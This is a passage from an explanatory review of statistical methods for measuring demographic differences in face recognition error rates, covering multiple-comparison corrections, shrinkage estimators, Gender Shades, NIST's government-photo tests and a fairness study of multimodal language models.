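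Resampling can also test whether group size explains a gap. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) drew 860 people at random from each of three age groups, 100 times. The software still did much worse with the oldest group, so its smaller size was not the cause. But this method understates the uncertainty, because 860 people made up 80% of the oldest group, so the draws from that group were largely the same people. For a simple error rate, samples that overlap this much vary only about half as much as fresh samples would.

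### Many groups, many false alarms

A tester who compares enough groups will eventually find a difference. Schuckers and Purnapatra's team describes a study with four ethnic groups, five levels of education, three genders and five age groups, 17 groups in all. If the software treats everyone alike, and the tester checks each group separately at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 58%, assuming the checks are independent. Combining all four attributes gives 300 groups, with about 15 false alarms expected.

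The standard solution is to require stronger evidence for each comparison. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, tests the comparison with the strongest evidence at 5%/17, the next at 5%/16, and so on until one fails. Both methods limit the overall risk of a false alarm to 5%, but they make real differences harder to detect.

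Sutariya and Petersen also cut the number of comparisons by testing each group only against people who differ from it in every attribute, such as young women against older men. This can miss fairness gerrymandering. For example, if the software fails equally often for Black women and White men, comparing the two shows no difference, even if it works much better for everyone else.

Schuckers and Purnapatra's team instead calculate one margin of error for all groups together:

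1. Draw people with replacement from each group, keeping all of each person's attempts.
2. Calculate the groups' error rates in the new sample, and shift them so that every group has the same expected rate.
3. Record the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate.
4. Repeat this at least 500 times, and take a high percentile of those distances as the margin.

A group counts as different if its real rate is further from the overall rate than this margin. Officials can understand the result without knowing statistics, but the margin widens as the tester adds groups.

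In a follow-up study, Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues applied a similar method to arrest photographs of 13,160 people, with an overall FNMR of 2.96%. Women (5.66%) and White people (5.30%) were clearly outside the margin. Whether people aged 17 to 30 (3.47%) were outside it depended on which groups shared the margin. At 90% confidence, their rate was inside the margin for all seven groups by race, gender and age (2.14% to 3.78%) but just outside the margin for the three age groups alone (2.47% to 3.45%). The researchers therefore advise testers to decide before they start whether to use one margin for all the groups or a separate margin for each characteristic.

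*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) uses such a margin to decide which groups to call "inequitable" and notes that the margin's width depends mostly on the number of people in a group. A small test therefore has a wide margin, and falling within it does not show that a group fares as well as the others.

### How many people a test needs

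The variance formula can also be turned around to find the size of test needed. Suppose the FNMR is 1% in one group and 2% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, with one attempt per person, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/(0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

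| Test | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% against 2%, one attempt each | 2,300 |
| 1% against 2%, ten attempts each, ρ = 0.2 | 650 |
| 1% against 2%, one attempt each, Bonferroni correction for 17 comparisons | 4,300 |
| 5% against 10%, one attempt each | 430 |

With 50 groups, a test would have to include about 115,000 people to detect an error rate that doubles from 1% to 2% between any two groups, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. Government photograph archives can be that large, but tests with volunteers almost never are, so statisticians have looked for ways to get more information from small groups.

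### Subtracting the chance part of a gap

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common measures of group differences, including the difference and the ratio between the worst and best groups. In simulations with 5,000 people, all six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the researchers divided the same people into more groups. A tester who compares the differences among 40 language groups with those among 15 age groups could therefore conclude that language matters more than age, even if the true variation were identical.

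For one of the summaries, the variance of the groups' rates, they could calculate the overstatement exactly. On average,

measured variance = true variance + average of the squared standard errors.

The remedy is to estimate each group's standard error, square it, and subtract the average of these squares from the measured variance. In the earlier example of twelve groups of 100 people, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The subtraction would remove roughly all of this variation, as it should, because the true rates were equal. Sometimes the subtraction gives a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero.

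Putting a confidence interval around the corrected figure takes a second correction. The original sample already contains chance variation, and every bootstrap resample adds another layer of it. Subtracting only one layer leaves the interval too high. Lum and colleagues checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance in simulated tests with 100 groups:

| True rates and group sizes | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
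|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups did not differ, the uncorrected intervals never included the right answer. The correction also mattered on real data, for a model that predicts from US census records whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals suggested definite differences by race and by age in how often the model recognised high earners, but with both corrections the intervals included zero.

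The method produces one number for the whole partition, so anyone who wants to act on the result still has to find out which group fares worst. It also treats each decision as independent, so a face recognition tester whose data include repeated attempts by the same person would have to account for the correlation between those attempts.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Shrinkage produces an estimate for each group by pulling its measured rate towards the overall rate, and pulls hardest where the data are thinnest. One version, empirical Bayes, uses

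estimate = overall rate + τ²/(τ² + SE²) × (measured rate − overall rate),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. A large group has a small standard error and keeps most of its measured difference. A small group loses most of it. With an overall rate of 5%:

| Failures in the cell | Measured rate | Estimate if τ is 1 point | Estimate if τ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
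| 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 5.5% | 22% |

The estimate depends almost completely on τ for the small cell but hardly at all for the large cell. Testers usually have to estimate τ from the same data.

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea further to deal with how quickly groups shrink as attributes are added. In a set of US census records, the smallest group had 9,216 people when the records were divided by gender, 963 when nationality was added and 5 when race was added too. The paper's preferred model first predicts each group's rate from its attributes, so data on women in general inform the estimate for Black women. It then adjusts that prediction as far as the group's own data justify. Because the model is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible values along with each estimate.

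To test it, they used 1% of the census data to calculate a measure of the largest ratio between groups, then compared it with the result from all the data. Raw counts were typically wrong by a factor of about 8, and the preferred model by a factor of about 1.4. On records from COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, the model reduced the error much less, from a factor of about 1.7 to about 1.5. The choice of model also matters, since a Bayesian neural network did worse than raw counts on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the models, because the researchers took the "true" answer from the middle of all the methods' full-data estimates.

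Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use regression for the same purpose:

1. Calculate the measured rate in every cell.
2. Describe each cell by its race, its sex, its age band and its particular combination of the three, and add other facts that might explain errors. For hospital patients these included earlier admissions. For face recognition they could include image quality.
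3. Fit a regression that predicts the cell rates from these descriptions, giving large cells more weight and penalising every effect that is not zero.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty by checking predictions against data left out of the fit.

The regression returns the measured rates unchanged when there is no penalty, and gives every cell the same rate when the penalty is very large. The best penalty is usually in between, where the estimates are slightly biased but vary much less by chance.

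Herlihy and colleagues tried this on 5,000 hospital records divided into 32 cells, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. Their estimates were far more accurate than the measured rates, especially in the small cells, although simpler shrinkage did almost as well. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A 20% narrowing is a modest gain, equivalent to testing about 50% more people.

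The regression can also test whether the errors for a crossed group are simply the sum of separate effects of race and sex, or whether the combination has an additional effect. But all these methods share a weakness, which is that they assume a group resembles related groups until the data show otherwise. In the example where the software fails 5% of Black women and White men but 1% of everyone else, race and sex have no separate effects, so the model's starting prediction is 3% for every cell. With small cells, the estimates would stay close to 3% and would not show the difference between the groups.

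### Small cells and the people in them

The simplest way to deal with small cells is to leave them out. Sutariya and Petersen let the user set a minimum size, and many testers merge small groups into a category such as "other". A low minimum achieves little because, by the rule of three, 25 people without a single failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 12%. A high minimum removes many groups. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) divided FairFace, a dataset designed to be balanced by race, sex and age, into 126 cells. The largest cell, White women in their twenties, had 2,972 images. The smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, had 22, so even a minimum of 25 images would exclude it.

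Herlihy and colleagues object that a test which drops or merges small groups may miss harm to the people most at risk, and that nobody will then fix it. Lum and colleagues add that this further marginalises groups that are already marginalised. The danger is greater if developers also trained the software on few examples of these people. Merging is no safer than dropping, since a category of "other" can average a badly served group with several well served ones. Foulds and colleagues, who study the problem, still merged Native Americans into "other" in both of their datasets because there were so few of them.

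One reply is to keep every group but weight them differently. Kotwal and Marcel note that weighting groups by size suppresses the ones a system is most likely to treat unfairly, while weighting them by the inverse of their size lets a handful of people dominate the result. Their compromise gives the most weight to groups about half as large as they would be if the sample were divided equally. Smaller groups get somewhat less weight, but under their formula a group with almost nobody in it still counts as much as one with a full equal share. This keeps small groups from disappearing but doesn't make their error rates more reliable.

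Another option is to publish the raw counts and a confidence interval for every cell, next to any shrunken estimate. Readers can then see that the system failed on three of ten people and that the model's estimate of the failure rate is 5.5%. This leaves nobody out of the results, but readers must decide which figure to believe.

Of the ways to handle small cells, only testing more people from them adds information. For the cell with three failures among ten people, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%, well above the overall rate of 5%. Yet even if the true rate is 5% everywhere, a test with 50 cells of ten people has a 44% chance of producing at least one cell with three or more failures. A follow-up with 100 new people from that cell would produce about 5 failures if the first result was due to chance, and about 30 if it was accurate. The follow-up should not count the original ten,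 because their failures are why the tester picked that cell.

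## Gender Shades and the use of race-by-sex groups

The best-known case for grouping people by race and sex together comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that label the person in a single photograph female or male. This is sex classification, not face recognition, so the test produced no false matches or false non-matches. The study sorted the same results by sex, by skin type and by both together, and for every system the gap was widest between groups defined by both.

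Gender Shades used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose countries with many women in parliament and skin tones near opposite ends of the range. They grouped people by skin type instead of race because racial categories cover many skin tones and differ between countries. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The researchers then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly because a type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one type.

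| People given the wrong label | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women (271 people) | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men (318) | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women (296) | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men (385) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
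| **Gap by sex, in points** | 8.1 | 20.6 | 14.7 |
| **Gap by skin type** | 12.2 | 11.8 | 19.2 |
| **Gap by both** | 20.8 | 33.8 | 34.4 |

The study's headline comparison is between IBM's 34.7% error rate for darker women and Face++'s 0.8% rate for lighter men, which was the highest of the three systems for that group. IBM's own error rate for lighter men was 0.3%, or one misclassified man.

Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of "female" labels that were wrong, but their numbers do not fit that definition. If Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of the women and 0.7% of the men, then 98.9% of its "female" labels were right, yet the paper lists 98.9% as the true positive rate. Gender Shades appears to have swapped the names of the two measures, so the table above treats the error rate as the share of people in each group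 who got the wrong label.

Each error is counted for one person, so a group's error rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. Crossing the groups could therefore only widen the gap or leave it unchanged, and the size of the increase is more informative. If being a woman and having darker skin each added a fixed amount to the error rate, IBM's rate for darker-skinned women would be the rate for lighter-skinned men plus 6.8 points for sex and 11.7 for skin type, or 18.8%. The measured rate was nearly twice that. The same calculation gives 7.7% for Microsoft, against a measured 20.8%, and 5.9% for Face++, against 34.5%.

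Face++ is the clearest example of what the coarse partitions concealed. Its error rate was 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, but this difference was entirely among women. Face++ did as well with darker men as with lighter men, so the error rates by skin type alone made its results for darker men look worse than they were.

Photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa's 437 members alone. Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women and no one in the other groups. Face++ and IBM mislabelled 36.0% and 33.1% of the darker women. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, although the set has only about 27 lighter women, too few to establish that their true error rate was near zero.

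### What the skin-type groups stood for

About 97% of the darker faces came from African parliaments and 87% of the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments, so the two groups differed in ancestry, hairstyle, make-up and dress as well as skin tone. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these factors in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. All of them were affiliated with IBM, one of the audited companies. They assembled a near-copy of the dataset, with 1,204 faces, and ran three kinds of experiment.

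Muthukumar and colleagues first changed the brightness of the skin in photographs by two different methods and passed the altered photographs to IBM's classifier. Lightening the photographs of 212 darker women corrected the label for 5 of them by one method and 9 by the other. Darkening those of 296 lighter women produced no new errors by one method and 2 by the other. They conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. The darkening result supports this conclusion well, but the lightening result is less clear because the classifier had mislabelled only about 35 of the darker women, so 9 corrections would be around a quarter of the errors.

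Next they looked at hair. Most of the darker women whom the software took for men had short hair, and short hair was more common among the darker women (72%) than the lighter ones (46%). Yet hair length did not account for the whole gap:

| Women labelled correctly by IBM's system | Darker | Lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

The researchers then trained other classifiers on faces cropped to leave out the hair, and darker women still had the most errors. This shows that a gap can arise without hair, and the researchers take it as evidence that hair was not the cause. But results from classifiers trained without hair cannot show whether IBM's product relied on it.

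Finally, they used a method that finds the smallest part of an image sufficient to produce a given label. For women, it picked out lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. They suggest that classifiers trained mostly on celebrities of European descent had learned a narrow model of what a woman's face looks like. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because they could not look inside IBM's system and applied the method to their own network instead.

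Buolamwini and Gebru had already acknowledged that the errors might come from face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were correlated with darker skin and rare in the training data, so the disagreement is about causes. Grouping faces by both skin tone and sex showed who was getting the wrong label, whatever the reason, but a company that responded only by adding darker skin tones to its training data might not have fixed the errors.

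### Retests by auditors and vendors

All three companies released new versions within about seven months of the original audit. A follow-up audit in August 2018 tested them on the same photographs and found that the gap in error rates between the best and worst of the four groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Darker women still had the highest error rate in every system. The follow-up also tested systems from two companies not in the first audit, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's system mislabelled 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter men.

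IBM retested its software on a replica of the dataset and reported a 3.5% error rate for darker women. The follow-up audit found 17.0%, and Muthukumar and colleagues found 17.5% in the same month. IBM had counted only labels with a confidence above 99%, whereas the auditors counted every label. Excluding low-confidence labels can make a system look much more accurate on a group it is often unsure about.

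In January 2019, Amazon published a rebuttal, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It describes a test of sex classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and reports no significant difference in accuracy across ethnicities. The test used a newer version of the software, different photographs and different demographic groups, any of which could explain why its result differed from the auditors'. Amazon did not report error rates for each combination of ethnicity and sex, which is where the auditors had found the problem.

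AWS also objected, correctly, that sex classification is a poor guide to face recognition, because the two use different technology and training data. Its evidence that the face recognition was sound is weaker. Amazon searched for the parliamentarians in a database of a million other faces and found no false positives at its recommended threshold. The measured FPIR was therefore zero for every group, and Amazon did not report how many mated searches failed at that threshold.

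### Eight groups in face matching

Robinson and colleagues applied race-by-sex groups to face matching with Balanced Faces in the Wild, their dataset of 800 people divided equally by ethnic group and sex. They mainly asked whether one threshold could serve all eight groups, and found that it produced false match rates that differed between groups by up to a factor of two.

As a remedy they proposed a separate threshold for each group. The tester picks a target FMR, takes the scores of non-mated pairs in one group, finds the threshold that exactly that share of them reaches, and repeats this for the other groups. Every group then has the target FMR by construction. What remains is the difference in FNMR:

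| FNMR | One threshold, target FMR 10% | Own threshold, 10% | One threshold, 0.01% | Own threshold, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 13.3% | 11.8% | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Asian men | 11.7% | 11.0% | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Black women | 13.0% | 12.1% | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| Black men | 11.9% | 10.9% | 52.6% | 52.0% |
| Indian women | 11.9% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Indian men | 10.5% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 51.9% |
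| White women | 12.2% | 10.6% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| White men | 10.4% | 9.0% | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| **Gap, in points** | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With a single threshold and a target of 10%, Asian women fare worst and White men best. With a target of 0.01%, White women fare worst and Indian women best, and White men fare worse than Indian and Black men and women. Giving each group its own threshold at 10% makes Black women the worst-off group and slightly widens the gap in false non-match rate (FNMR).

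None of these rankings is secure, because each group's 30,000 mated pairs come from only 100 people. If pairs from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, then at the 10% setting chance would be expected to produce a gap of about 3 percentage points among eight groups with identical true rates, which is as large as the gap measured there.

In the table, separate thresholds lowered FNMR in all eight groups at every setting the researchers tried, which is odd because regrouping alone cannot do this. With the same scores, a group's FNMR falls only if its threshold falls, and a lower threshold lets in more false matches. If all eight thresholds could fall without exceeding the target false match rate, the global threshold must have been stricter than the target required. At least some of the reported gain in accuracy would then come from a looser standard rather than from treating the groups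 separately.

### Whether to give each group its own threshold

A system with group-specific thresholds has to know which group a person belongs to. Robinson and colleagues assumed that the ethnicity of the person in the query photograph was known, though they report similar results when software estimated it. When such an estimate is wrong, as it sometimes will be, the system applies a threshold meant for another group. A follow-up paper, *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021), avoids the need to know the group. It trains an additional step that removes information about the group from the feature vectors while keeping information about identity, so that a single threshold works more evenly across groups.

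The same paper suggests dividing the groups more finely, for example into North and South Indians, or Black Africans and African Americans. Equalising the false match rate across the eight race-by-sex groups does not equalise it among the subgroups within each one, so a threshold set for all Black women could still be too lenient for older Black women and too strict for younger ones.

*Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020) uses no demographic labels. It groups faces into clusters with similar feature vectors and adjusts the scores for each cluster. The best thresholds varied widely across clusters, from 0.3 to 0.7, which the paper presents as a reason to treat faces more individually.

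*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports results both with separate thresholds for each group and with a single threshold. However, it strongly discourages using separate thresholds to measure a product that has only one, for much the same reason as Grother and colleagues, because this makes the groups look more equal than they would be in use. The paper instead follows the ISO/IEC standard, which recommends one threshold for everybody.

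### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can also compare faces, although most were not built for it. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine openly available models by asking each to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. One model was discarded because it gave only two different answers. The other eight had 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results do not extend to the much larger commercial models.

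The researchers sampled 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames, and labelled them by ethnicity and sex. They also used RFW, which has 6,000 pairs for each of four ethnic groups but no sex labels. They summarised accuracy with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same. The table gives the group with the highest EER in each partition.

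| Model | EER, all of IJB-C | Worst ethnic group, IJB-C | Worse sex, IJB-C | Worst ethnic group, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | White (5.5%) | Women (5.4%) | African (35.3%) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | White (9.1%) | Women (8.3%) | African (39.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | White (11.1%) | Women (11.0%) | African (40.9%) |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | White (11.9%) | Women (12.5%) | African (42.0%) |
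| Valley2 | 16.2% | East Asian (19.9%) | Women (16.8%) | African (45.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.9% | African (23.6%) | Women (23.2%) | African (49.0%) |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 30.9% | African (32.7%) | Men (31.7%) | African (52.8%) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | White (35.8%) | Women (35.6%) | African (53.3%) |

The ethnic group with the worst results varies by model on IJB-C, but on RFW it is the same for all eight models. On IJB-C, five of those models performed better on that group than on White people. The two datasets use nearly identical ethnic categories, so the reversal comes from the photographs or the labelling rather than the choice of categories.

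FaceLLM-8B, the only model trained specifically for faces, had an EER of 5.5% for White people and 4.7% for Africans on IJB-C. The African figure comes from about 670 comparisons and has a standard error of at least 0.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On RFW, the model's EER was 35.3% for Africans and 21.2% for Asians. With 6,000 pairs in each group, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. But all the models did so badly on RFW, some no better than guessing, that none could be used in practice on photographs like these.

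A drawback of these EERs is that each group's EER is calculated at a different threshold. FaceLLM-8B's highest EER on RFW is 1.7 times its lowest. When Öztürk and colleagues applied one threshold to everyone, the highest FMR was 4.8 times the lowest.

They also conclude that differences by sex were consistently smaller than differences by ethnicity. This conclusion depends partly on how they calculated the Gini coefficient. They left out the factor n/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups, so the coefficient has a lower maximum for two sexes than for four ethnic groups. At a target FMR of 10%, the highest coefficient for any model was 0.123 by sex and 0.172 by ethnicity. With the factor included, these become 0.25 and 0.23, and the order reverses. Three of the eight models then show more inequality by sex than by ethnicity, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the more accurate models.

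Öztürk and colleagues leave the analysis of ethnicity combined with sex to future work. Four of the five most accurate models on IJB-C did worst with White people among the ethnic groups and worse with women than with men, but they did not necessarily do worst with White women. In *Gender Shades*, for example, Face++ had a higher error rate for darker faces than for lighter ones, yet it did best with darker men.

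## Passport, visa and arrest photographs: the NIST tests

Sorting people by region, sex and age at once takes far more photographs than volunteers can supply, but governments have them. For their 2019 study of 189 algorithms, Grother and colleagues used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections:

| Collection | Image quality | Recorded about each person |
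|---|---|---|
| Arrest photographs | Good | Sex, age, race |
| Applications for immigration benefits | Good | Sex, age, country of birth |
| Visa applications | Good | Sex, age, country of birth |
| Border crossings | Lower | Sex, age, country of birth |

The algorithms were prototypes from 99 developers, mostly companies, so the results describe 2019 technology, not products on sale today. The tests were unusually large, and in one experiment on application photographs NIST made about 195 billion comparisons between different people, drawn from a pool of 696,288.

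### Country of birth in place of race

Only the arrest records had a race label. For the other collections, Grother and colleagues used country of birth, limited to 24 countries in seven regions: Eastern Europe, Central America, West Africa, the Caribbean, East Africa, South Asia and East Asia. Someone born in Poland or Ghana probably has ancestors from there, but it is much harder to infer the ancestry of someone born in France, Britain or the United States. The results by country therefore leave out people such as Black Britons and French people of Vietnamese descent.

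NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025, discusses how finely to divide people into groups. "Asia" is too coarse because it covers people who look very different. Ethnic group would be much finer (the slides name eight in Nigeria alone, the largest with 30% of the population), but NIST has no records of ethnicity. Country of birth lies in between. NIST now often merges several countries into a region, which gives larger samples and results that are easier to read.

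Measured false match rates can differ greatly even between neighbouring countries. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a trade body's response to the 2019 study, cites an accurate algorithm with an FMR of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in Ethiopia. A single figure for East Africa would hide this difference. The association argues that the two countries' main ethnic groups are closely related, so something besides ethnicity, such as the way officials took or labelled the photographs, must have affected the results. Labelling errors can raise the measured FMR, because if an archive lists one person under two names, a correct match between the two records counts as a false match.

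Merging countries also lowers FMR by adding mixed pairs, as the pair formula predicts. The slides give the rate for every pairing of 22 countries, for one algorithm and for men aged 20 to 35. Their South Asian region includes Iran and Iraq as well as India and Pakistan. Two Indian men match falsely about once in 3,700 comparisons, but an Indian and an Iranian only about once in 55,000. If each country supplies the same number of men, the regional rates are:

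| Pairs compared | South Asia | Eastern Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men from the same country | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 28,000 | 5.1 |
| Two men from the same region | 1 in 11,600 | 1 in 34,000 | 3.0 |

Comparing men from across a region, rather than from the same country, halves the false match rate for South Asia but hardly changes it for Eastern Europe, because the software falsely matches Poles, Russians and Ukrainians with one another almost as often as with their compatriots. The South Asian rate therefore falls from 5.1 to 3.0 times the Eastern European rate, although the software and its threshold are the same.

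### The worst-served groups in 2019

In the application photographs, false match rates varied most by country of birth. They differed between countries by a factor of up to 100, and were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

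Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of this order. They had low false match rates for East Asians, sometimes lower than for White people, perhaps because their developers trained them on more East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues chose not to average results across algorithms, comparing that to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

The arrest photographs allowed a comparison by race, and the ranking depended on the type of error:

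| Race recorded at arrest | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian | Highest | Raised |
| Asian | Raised | Raised |
| Black | Raised | Lowest |
| White | Low | Low |

Black people would appear to be the group the software served best if a tester reported only false non-matches, but among those it served badly if the tester reported only false matches. The groups' ranking by false matches also depended on sex and on the algorithm.

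Krishnapriya and colleagues at the Florida Institute of Technology had already found the same contrast. According to Grother and colleagues' summary, Krishnapriya's team ran four algorithms on arrest photographs of 10,350 African Americans and 2,769 White people. The African Americans had around ten times as many false matches but fewer false non-matches. The NIST study is stronger evidence because two of these four algorithms were too inaccurate to represent commercial products.

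This pattern could arise if an algorithm shifted the scores for all pairs of Black faces slightly upward, whether or not the two photographs showed the same person. At a shared threshold, this would have the same effect as setting a looser threshold for Black people alone. Such a shift cannot explain the results for Asian people and American Indians, who had more errors of both kinds than White people. For these groups, either the algorithms were worse at telling people apart or the photographs were worse.

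The ranking by false non-matches changed again in the border photographs, where people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have more false non-matches, especially older people. These photographs were grouped by country of birth instead of race, and they were also taken differently. Grother and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to the photography. Police photographers use a set-up designed to give good pictures of people of all races, while border officers take pictures quickly in whatever light there is. The low rate for Black people in the arrest photographs may have a separate cause, since faces change with age and the time between two arrests may have differed by race.

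False non-match rates rarely differed between groups by more than a factor of three, whereas false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. When both images were good application photographs, false non-matches were so rare that any gap between groups was hard to measure.

### One algorithm, several ratios

The 2019 study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, too many for most buyers to use. In July 2022 NIST published a draft report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NIST IR 8429), on how to reduce dozens of error rates to a few numbers. The trade-press article *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, in Biometric Update, reported that bias had decreased since 2019 but that the size of the improvement was hard to measure. Verihubs, a vendor, cites an example from the NIST report in which, at the same threshold, the FMR was 1 in 25,000 for Polish men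 aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over.

The summary page that NIST now maintains has two tables, which differ in more than the type of error:

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | 5 regions × 5 age bands × 2 sexes = 50 cells | Regions only |
| Photographs | Good portraits | Airport photographs against good portraits |
| Threshold set for an overall FMR of | 0.003% | 0.001% |

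No single installed system would therefore produce both sets of figures. The false non-match table may also understate the range of error rates, because dividing the regions by sex and age could widen the range but never narrow it.

For false matches, NIST compares only people of the same sex, age band and region, which gives 50 groups. It publishes the worst-to-best ratio across all of these groups, as well as separate ratios for particular regions, for women against men and for people over 65 against people aged 20 to 35. To compare women with men, for example, it calculates the ratio for each of the 25 combinations of region and age band and takes the geometric mean.

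NIST's slides give the detailed rates for an algorithm called innovatrics_011. They cover six countries instead of five regions, which makes 60 cells. Averaging these rates in NIST's way gives the following results:

| Partition | Highest FMR | Lowest FMR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 1 in 670 | Men, 1 in 2,550 | 3.8 |
| Age | Over 65, 1 in 560 | 35–50, 1 in 2,330 | 4.1 |
| Country of birth | Kenya, 1 in 710 | Poland, 1 in 9,500 | 13 |
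| All three | Nigerian women over 65, 1 in 72 | Polish men aged 35–50, 1 in 24,000 | 330 |

All four ratios describe the same scores at the same threshold. The first three are smaller because each compares averages over many cells. For example, the rate for women combines young Polish women at 1 in 10,000 with elderly Nigerian women at 1 in 72. A geometric mean, like an ordinary average, lies between the smallest and largest values it combines, so the ratio over single cells must be at least as large as the others. Under NIST's method, a finer partition also cannot make a gap disappear, because none of these averages includes mixed pairs.

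Multiplying the other three ratios together accounts for most of the 330. If country, sex and age each changed the rate by a fixed factor, the ratio would be about 13 × 3.8 × 4.1, or roughly 210 using the unrounded ratios. The measured ratio is about one and a half times that, so some combinations of country, sex and age have higher false match rates than the separate ratios predict. For example, women have 3.8 times as many false matches as men on average, but the ratio is only 1.3 among Chinese people aged 12 to 20 and reaches 16 among Indians aged 50 to 65.

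Two reversals are hidden in the same rates. Kenyans have the highest rate by country, but the worst single cell is Nigerian. Indians have a higher rate than Mexicans overall, yet this is true only of the women:

| FMR | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 in 2,170 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Women | 1 in 390 | 1 in 710 |
| Both sexes | 1 in 920 | 1 in 1,100 |

The nominal FMR for this threshold is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, but all 60 cells have higher rates, probably because NIST set the threshold on other photographs or on less closely matched pairs. It did so in the 2019 experiment with 195 billion comparisons, where it set the threshold on arrest photographs. A buyer who relied on the nominal rate would underestimate false matches between elderly Nigerian women by a factor of 460.

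### Two algorithms that change places

The slides give the same rates for a second algorithm, mt_003, at a threshold with the same nominal FMR. Which of the two is fairer depends on the ratio:

| Ratio of false match rates | innovatrics_011 | mt_003 | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of 60 cells | 330 | 500 | innovatrics_011 |
| Worst cell to geometric mean of all cells | 18 | 15 | mt_003 |
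| Worst to best of six countries | 13 | 26 | innovatrics_011 |
| Kenya to Poland | 13 | 2.2 | mt_003 |
| India to Poland | 10 | 2.6 | mt_003 |
| China to Poland | 11 | 0.1 | About equal |
| Women to men | 3.8 | 2.2 | mt_003 |
| Over 65 to 20–35 | 4.1 | 6.1 | innovatrics_011 |

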